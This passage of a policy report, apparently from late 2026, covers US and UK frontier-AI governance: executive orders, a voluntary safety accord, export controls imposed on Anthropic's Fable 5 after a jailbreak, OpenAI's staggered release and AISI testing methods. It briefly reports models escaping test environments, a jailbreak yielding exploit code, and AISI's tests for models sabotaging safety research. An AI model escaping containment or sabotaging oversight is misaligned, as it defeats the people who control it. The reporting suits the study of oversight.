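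Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. WLF counts this as the task force's first win, and in practice it was. But according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the parties had agreed to wait for a later motion, and the court had not found the law unconstitutional. Colorado's legislators then replaced the law with a narrower one. The lawsuit probably helped, though Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) notes that efforts to amend and delay the law had begun before the Justice Department got involved.

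In July 2026, several months late, the FTC published a proposed policy statement arguing that federal rules against deceiving consumers override conflicting state laws (FTC, 2026). It used Colorado's law as its example, although Colorado had already repealed it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital-rights group, replied that the agency can't override state AI laws that Congress has left alone. In August the Justice Department backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). It filed a statement of interest, which gives the court the government's opinion without making it a party to the case.

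None of this affected the two state laws on frontier models, California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act. There is no public sign that the Justice Department had sued over either by early December 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order. California's law took effect on schedule, and in May 2026 OpenAI published a governance document explaining how it complied. Developers did not all side with the administration. xAI went to court against Colorado, but according to WLF, Anthropic argued that any federal override of state laws should be read narrowly.

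The order may still have discouraged some legislators from introducing bills, which would be hard to detect. But by the end of June, Illinois legislators had approved a frontier AI bill, S.B. 315, with the mandatory outside evaluation that California and New York had dropped.

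## The US executive orders of 2026 and voluntary review before release

The US government was testing frontier models by agreement with their developers before President Trump addressed the subject in Executive Order 14409. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements with the institute, by then renamed CAISI, on 5 May 2026, four weeks before the order.

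### What CAISI can test

The May agreements let CAISI evaluate a model before and after its public release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Developers may also give CAISI a version with weaker safeguards, or none. A finished model normally refuses to help with a cyberattack. If a tester asks it to break into a network and it refuses, the tester learns that a safeguard worked once, but not whether the model could have done it. That matters because someone who stole the model could remove its safeguards.

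The trade news site MeriTalk reports that CAISI has renegotiated the older agreements since 2024 to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, which had come to centre on national security. The centre has also been renamed twice, for similar reasons. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the word "safety" from its name in June 2025. The second renaming came in autumn 2026, when federal agencies were replacing the term "artificial intelligence" on the president's instructions.

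Some of the results are public. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before release. In September 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it could test without an agreement because anyone can download them. To test an unreleased American model, CAISI needs the developer's consent, and a developer that disliked the findings could release the model anyway.

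### The review procedure in Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, created a separate review for models with advanced hacking abilities. The order told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) to design the review. CAISI is not in charge of it, but the three agencies had to consult its parent, the Commerce Department. That requirement was added after a draft from May. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, lists it as one of two notable differences between the draft and the signed order.

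Suppose Corvane wants to give Petrel to a few banks and power companies on 1 June 2027 and to everyone else on 1 July. Under Section 3 of the order, it could go through the following steps:

1. While Petrel is still in development, Corvane asks the government whether it is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using a classified benchmark.
2. If the answer is yes, Corvane gives the government access for up to 30 days before the banks and power companies get the model, so from 2 May at the earliest.
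3. Corvane and the government choose those first customers, the "trusted partners", together.

The government's access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These protect Corvane's trade secrets and also the public, because a stolen copy of Petrel would be a powerful hacking tool.

The order doesn't specify what officials should do with their 30 days or what happens if they find something alarming, and it sets no standard that a model must meet. So Corvane could give Petrel to the banks on 1 June whatever the officials thought of it.

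The trusted partners are meant to give defenders a head start. The order, as published in the Federal Register, also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to check reports of software vulnerabilities and coordinate the distribution of patches. If one of Corvane's banks used Petrel to find a flaw in widely used payment software, the bank could report it to the clearinghouse, which would confirm the flaw and help get it fixed. With luck, most users would have the patch by July, when criminals could start using Petrel to look for the same flaw. The order directs CISA to help smaller organisations, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get access to covered models where appropriate.

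### From 90 days to 30

The signed order also shortened the government's access. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the signed order cut this to a month. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR.

Companies had reason to want a shorter review period, since competitors may release stronger models during a three-month wait. A 30-day review need not delay a launch. Corvane would need about four weeks for most of its own evaluations under the EU's Code of Practice, and it could let the government test Petrel during the same weeks. A 90-day review would have continued for two months after those evaluations ended.

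The cut to 30 days does limited harm to the defenders' head start, because those days are for the government and the banks and power companies begin work only afterwards. The order sets no minimum or maximum for the time between their access and general release. If Corvane gave them Petrel on 1 June and released it to the public on 2 June, it would have followed the procedure but left them only a day to prepare, defeating its purpose. A longer gap before general release would have helped hospitals and utilities more than another 60 days of government testing, but neither version of the order is known to have included one.

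### How voluntary the review is

Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This makes it hard for an official to tell Corvane that the order requires it to wait.

But the clause limits only what officials can do under Section 3. It doesn't stop them from restricting a model under another law, and Section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing powers. The government used one of those powers, export control, against two Anthropic models ten days after Trump signed the order. A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary review has to consider what officials might do to its next model if it refuses.

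Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's "current approach". This is wrong about the order's text but plausible as a description of how companies feel they have to behave. Unlike a company that needs a licence, though, one that cooperates because it fears a restriction can refuse, and the government then has to find a statute that fits the case and be ready to defend its use in court.

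### The unpublished framework

The order gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to work out the details. They completed the framework in August 2026 but didn't publish it, so companies have to rely on what officials tell them privately about its terms.

The main objection is that a company can't sensibly agree to rules it hasn't read. Before handing over Petrel, Corvane's lawyers would want to know which agencies' staff could use it, whether contractors could too, what happens to the test results, and who decides if Corvane and the government disagree about a trusted partner. That decision could be worth a lot of money, because early access to a strong hacking model is valuable to a bank, and a competing bank left off the list might blame Corvane. A large developer with staff in Washington can probably get answers to these questions more easily than a small one can.

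There are good security reasons for secrecy. A published benchmark would show foreign governments which attacks American officials fear most, and perhaps which ones they can't yet stop. It would also let a developer train its model to score just below the threshold. A published list of trusted partners would show spies where they could steal an unreleased model.

These arguments justify keeping the benchmark and the list secret, but they justify hiding the procedure much less, because a foreign spy would gain very little from learning how long a review lasts or how a developer can object to a decision. The European Commission has published its rules for evaluating models, and the American agencies could have published a similar document with a classified annex.

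Secrecy also hides whatever the review achieves. If the NSA finds a weakness and the developer fixes it as a result, the public will learn of this only if the agency or the developer discloses it.

### The order and the accord of 29 September

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order and a voluntary safety accord. The heads or senior executives of six companies also signed the accord. Both documents use the phrase "super intelligence", and they are easy to confuse.

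Executive Order 14434 mostly concerns terminology. According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, federal agencies must use the new term in place of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order does not change existing statutes, regulations or contracts. In the order, "super intelligence" includes everything that already counts as AI in federal law, which means any machine-based system, arguably even an ordinary spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set.

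The order puts no duty on developers, but it directs the president's science adviser to propose a legal definition of super intelligence for Congress to adopt. The adviser had 60 days to draft it, ending on 28 November (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The definition could change which systems federal law covers, but only if Congress passed it.

The accord has more substance. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI testing in May, is not among the six. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the two-page document as asking for four layers of control:

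- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

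The part about hacking is a response to the incidents that summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments.

The board committee may be the most useful of the four. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. An internal safety team doesn't help much if executives in a hurry can overrule it without anyone else finding out. If the team also reports to independent directors, it can take its complaint to them.

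Among the accord's signatories, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had already accepted some outside scrutiny by signing the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which normally requires independent outside evaluation of the most advanced models. Evaluators under the Code test what a model can do, while auditors under the accord check whether the company's controls work. Meta has changed its position the most, at least on paper. It had refused to sign the Code but has now promised the White House that it will allow outside audits.

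None of the four commitments gives the government access to a model or to an audit report. The company hires the auditor, who reports to the company's board. The accord provides for less government access than Order 14409 does, although it covers more kinds of danger.

### What happens if a company breaks the accord

The accord has no penalty for breach, and the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also defended self-policing by arguing that models are too complex for outsiders to get into. That argument is odd because CAISI had agreements with five developers to examine their models, and the accord requires outside auditors.

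A broken promise could still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that falsely told the public it had an independent auditor. But the commission would have to show that the falsehood mattered to consumers, and Duball points out that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

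California's S.B. 53 offers a better way to hold Meta to the president's accord, because it makes a large developer's published safety framework enforceable. If Meta wrote the accord's commitments into its framework, the state's attorney general could enforce them, but Meta could leave them out. Enforcement would also rely on the kind of state law that the administration has been trying to weaken.

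### The October task force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other members named at the time were Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The group has a broad remit that includes outreach to consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, but an announcement can't give it legal powers over companies.

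Its first visible result was a set of dates. The September accord had none. After a meeting with the task force, the six companies agreed to the deadlines below, which the White House published on 3 December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports. (SpaceX, which owns xAI, appears in the statement in its place.)

| Deadline | What each company will do |
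|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house group that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have independent directors meet and check compliance |

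The dates make the accord easier to check, because in January anyone can ask Nvidia who its auditor is. But the accord sets no deadline for an auditor to finish its work and doesn't specify whether anyone outside the company will see it. The last commitment is only to "aim" to hold a meeting. A company could meet the first deadline without accepting any new constraint, by giving an existing team a new title.

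### What would make review binding

Congress would probably have to pass a law to turn any of this into a general duty to get approval before release. Duball reported at the end of September that Trump opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse, with the House speaker, Mike Johnson, calling consensus "elusive". The accord, however, says that it may eventually make sense to write its measures into law.

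Three serious proposals were under consideration by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Status | Revised bill, no Republican backer | New bill, no Republican backer | Discussion draft, one Republican backer |
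| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Release | Government can block a dangerous model | Government must approve the model first | Model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |

Of the three proposals, the FRONTIER Act would require the least of developers. Two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, proposed the original version, H.R. 9925, in July 2026, with Trahan, a Democrat, among its cosponsors. It would have required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties varying by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Trahan's revision,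 like the other two proposals, would leave stronger state laws in force, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The revised bill has no binding federal safety standards, so developers would presumably struggle to predict when the government would use its power to block.

As a licensing law, MONITOR would make Corvane wait until officials had finished reviewing Petrel, whereas today it can release the model after 30 days even if they haven't finished. This would give officials leverage, but a slow or understaffed regulator could hold up a harmless model. The EU's AI Office is an example of how small such a staff can be. MONITOR's use of independent organisations would ease the shortage, as long as those organisations can find qualified people and don't depend on the developers they check.

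SAFE is the only American measure so far that would clearly let the government constrain training as well as disclosure and release. Government evaluators would test a model before the company's own staff could use it, so US law would cover internal use, a question the EU's AI Act leaves open. CAISI could also make a company limit how fast its models' capabilities grow or how much it puts into developing them, and could require meaningful human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

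The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. People harmed in this way now have to rely on older laws. The plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, for example, accuse OpenAI of violating a California computer fraud statute and argue that the models' autonomy is no defence. A court may agree, but Anthropic told prospective investors that it was unclear which laws apply to such harm. A clear liability rule would give companies a reason to be careful even where officials don't check their work.

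SAFE's weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill passed, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the evaluators would start work in September 2028.

None of the three bills was close to becoming law. Bills that haven't passed lapse when a Congress ends, so FRONTIER and MONITOR will have to be reintroduced after 3 January 2027, and SAFE had not yet been introduced. Democrats take control of Congress that month, which should make hearings and votes easier to get. But overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, and in December the bills' supporters included only one Republican.

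## How the US government held back two companies' models in June 2026

Within weeks of announcing voluntary review, the Trump administration held back two companies' strongest models. It used export control law against Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after its launch, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. It asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to customers that officials had cleared, and OpenAI agreed.

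### The launch and the letter

Anthropic launched two versions of the same model on 9 June, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

The government had tested Fable before the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who says the company told officials the release date several times and they did not object. Another source told Reuters that officials had approved the release.

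Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

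The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. David Sacks says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. An Anthropic source says the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic may have refused because the government had not explained the threat.

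A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had switched off both models for all users by about 10 p.m.

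### How a rule about foreigners reached everyone

Export controls usually require a company to get a licence before sending listed items, such as advanced chips, to certain countries. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, can also write privately to a single company to require a licence for a particular kind of transaction. These "is informed" letters take effect at once, without public consultation. The department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

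When a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the "deemed export" rule treats the release as an export to that person's home country. The rule covers people on temporary visas, such as students and engineers, but not US citizens or permanent residents.

Suppose Corvane received such a letter about Petrel. It could quickly block internet connections from Germany, but it would still be serving a German student in Ohio, whose connection looks the same as her American neighbour's. Her email address and payment card don't show her citizenship either. People who use Petrel through a business are even harder to screen. If a bank in Chicago has built Petrel into its own tools, Corvane sees the bank's account but not the Indian engineer using it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that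 the rule can also reach software that sends prompts to a model automatically.

Anthropic said it disabled the models for everyone because the order applied immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A ban on use from abroad would have been much easier to comply with and could have left Fable on sale in the United States.

The letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could deny some of the researchers needed to fix a model access to it.

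### Whether export law allowed it

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

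The second ground fits a model with exceptional hacking skills, but it doesn't explain why the letter covered Canadians and Danes. A larger problem is that it's unclear whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question into a website and gets an answer.

Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might be controlling: the model's weights, its answers, and access to it. The weights are the easiest to treat as technology, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect some employees and no ordinary customers. The answers might also count as technology if they contain information needed to build or use controlled hacking tools. That theory would cover an answer explaining how to attack a power station, but not a recipe or a translated letter. The government can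 justify the directive as written only if access itself is an export.

BIS had long taken the opposite view. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules as long as the customer didn't receive the underlying technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, suggesting that BIS didn't already have that power.

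The government's best reply may be that a rival with access could train its own model on the answers (distillation), which would transfer some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule does not cover giving a foreigner a finished program, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The paper argues that giving access to a model should likewise not count as releasing it just because distillation is possible.

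The directive also drew a procedural objection from four House members, two from each party, who asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026, published by Rep. Liccardo's office). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the directive had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

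Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible". Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", and he is probably right about a ban on all foreign access. But the weakness of the legal case was little practical help to Anthropic, which had to decide within hours whether to risk prosecution. Even an urgent court order would have taken longer. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

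### How dangerous the jailbreak was

In his letter, Lutnick mentioned the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but did not describe a specific flaw. Sacks said publicly that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

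Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

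Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a large financial stake, but anyone with access to the other models and Amazon's report could check it. The government has not published a test of its own. Kessler told Congress that the directive was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that such evaluations were CAISI's job. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

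Officials had a reasonable worry on 12 June. Fable and Mythos shared the same underlying model, so a gap in Fable's safeguards might have exposed much more dangerous abilities than the first example showed. That would have justified a few days' pause while experts tested how far the jailbreak went, but it is a weaker justification for 18 days of controls.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the directive. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. This would help explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, since Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards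 than Fable and a way around Fable's safeguards revealed nothing new about it.

### What Anthropic changed

Mythos became available again first. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give it to more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

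Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also interrupts harmless coding and debugging work more often.

The company also promised to give government officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It promised to report serious jailbreaks to officials quickly and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments continued its existing testing agreement with CAISI.

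The directive therefore constrained release directly. It also led to changes in the safeguards and probably in Anthropic's procedures, but there is no sign that it changed the underlying model. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right in his final letter to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter did not define a breach or offer a hearing or an appeal.

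### OpenAI's staggered release

OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. The two White House offices that advise the president on cybersecurity and science asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

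OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June. Quartz (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the preview would have 20 partners, and quotes Altman as telling staff in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI described the procedure more mildly to Fortune, saying that it shared names and officials gave feedback.

OpenAI accepted the arrangement but argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The company called the preview a short-term step and the best route to a wide release within weeks.

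CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He did not list the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether they made the model safer or only satisfied officials.

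| Model | Restricted from | Access widened | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 12 June | 1 July, to all users | 19 |
| Mythos 5 | 12 June | 26 June, to more than 100 US institutions | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 9 July, to all users | 13 |

The figure for Fable is reliable because customers were using the model when Anthropic switched it off. The usual figure of 18 days runs to 30 June, when the controls were lifted, but access returned the next day. The 14-day figure for Mythos understates the interruption for its foreign partners, who were still waiting for access at the end of June.

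The figure of 13 days for GPT-5.6 is right only if OpenAI would otherwise have released the model to everyone on 26 June. OpenAI's complaint about the process suggests that it wanted to. But *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company planned two more weeks of human testing before the full launch, and in its announcement OpenAI gave the model's greater capabilities as a reason for a phased release. Some of the delay may therefore have been OpenAI's own choice.

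### Where the pressure came from

Executive Order 14409 required neither step, and the agencies were still designing its voluntary review. Anthropic acted under an export control order backed by criminal penalties, whether or not a court would eventually have upheld it.

No known law required OpenAI to agree to the government's request, but the company had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the directive to Anthropic a reminder that what companies offer voluntarily "can also be commanded". Fear of the same treatment can't fully explain why OpenAI agreed, though, because Axios' source says it had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline.

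Companies also had reason to think about government contracts. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, a label no American company had received before. The declaration excluded Claude from the military's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon.

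The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, so Anthropic brought two lawsuits. A federal court in California blocked one designation in March and ruled in August that it violated the company's right to free speech, because it rested on Anthropic's public comments about safe uses of Claude (Mealey's, *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a national security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

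This dispute was about terms of use. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for more purposes, and it would presumably have kept the same model if Anthropic had dropped the two restrictions. The designation penalised a developer for limiting how its own model could be used, so it isn't evidence that the government restrains dangerous models. It did, however, show other companies how damaging a quarrel with the administration could become.

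### Licensing or an emergency measure

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Fortune that the United States had operated an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or public transparency. Officials sometimes spoke as if models needed government approval. An administration official told Axios on 13 June that any model at Mythos' level or above would have to go through the administration. When Fable returned, Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

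The White House rejected this description. In July, when Axios reported that OpenAI had a "green light", an official replied, "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The official said that the companies alone decided timing and scope. On this view, the government was faced with two models that were unusually capable at hacking before its review process was ready, dealt with each separately, and withdrew within three weeks. It left other companies' models alone because officials thought none of them reached the level of Mythos.

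That account fairly explains why the government acted in June, but it overstates how much choice the companies had. Anthropic couldn't legally sell Fable to foreigners without a licence, and officials had to clear OpenAI's first customers. In practice, the government came close to licensing models this good at hacking during those weeks. But the companies didn't know what standard to meet, how long a decision could take or where to appeal, as they would have under a normal licensing law. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it uses a transparent and fair process set out in statute.

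In July, after both models were available again, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the route in the June order. His testimony makes it harder to treat the episode as a one-off emergency.

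## How the UK AI Security Institute tests models and what its tests change

AISI can constrain a developer only by persuasion, either by showing the company a problem it had missed or by telling ministers and the public about one. It has no power like the export controls that the US government used against Anthropic.

### Origin, money and staff

AISI grew out of a meeting in 2023 between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. Sunak recalled the executives saying that the pace of progress surprised even them. He announced the institute that November at the Bletchley Park summit.

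In June 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology employed only one AI researcher, according to AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, and it now has over 100 technical staff. Those below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest.

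The Star puts the government's backing for AISI at £360 million, while CAISI, its American counterpart, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British figure presumably covers several years, so the annual gap is smaller than it looks, but still large.

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the science department, not an independent regulator. When it launched, its job was to test models before and after release and to do its own safety research, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*.

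In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security". It wanted the institute to focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's research is still broader than the new name suggests. In 2026 AISI published work on whether AI makes office workers more productive and on why chatbots flatter their users.

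Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, Singapore and several other countries have set up similar institutes, many of which compare testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI also gives away its testing software, Inspect. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States.

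### One evaluation, from access to publication

Suppose Corvane, the imaginary developer, wants AISI to test Petrel before release. AISI can't test everything, and in October 2024 it said it focused on models likely to match or beat the best general-purpose models of the day. It would probably want to test Petrel but not Corvane's earlier 30-billion-parameter model.

**Access.** Corvane and AISI first agree on what the testers will get. No law sets the terms, and Corvane can refuse. If it agrees, it can give AISI a version of Petrel without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. But The Star reports that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their top models. They can measure what Petrel does, but they would struggle to identify which part of its training caused that behaviour.

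**Dangerous capabilities.** AISI then tests how people could use Petrel to cause harm. It can ask the model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically, which is quick but measures only the model's knowledge. AISI also tests the model's practical skills by having it work as an agent on long tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network. Other tests cover chemistry and biology, persuasion, and whether a model would sabotage safety research if a company used it to do that research.

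**Safeguards.** Next AISI switches the filters back on, and its red team tries to get past them. This shows what an ordinary customer could do with Petrel, while the tests without safeguards show what a thief with a stolen copy or a Corvane employee with special access could do. If Petrel were very bad at hacking, a weak hacking filter wouldn't matter much.

AISI sends its results to Corvane. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems it finds and report back.

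Corvane then decides whether to release Petrel, and AISI's findings cannot bind it. AISI has not asked for binding powers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wanted to help the industry develop standards.

AISI may publish its test results before or after a model's launch, or keep them private. It shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models but published detailed reports on only some of them. Since then it has named models more often, and in 2026 it published results on several from Anthropic and OpenAI.

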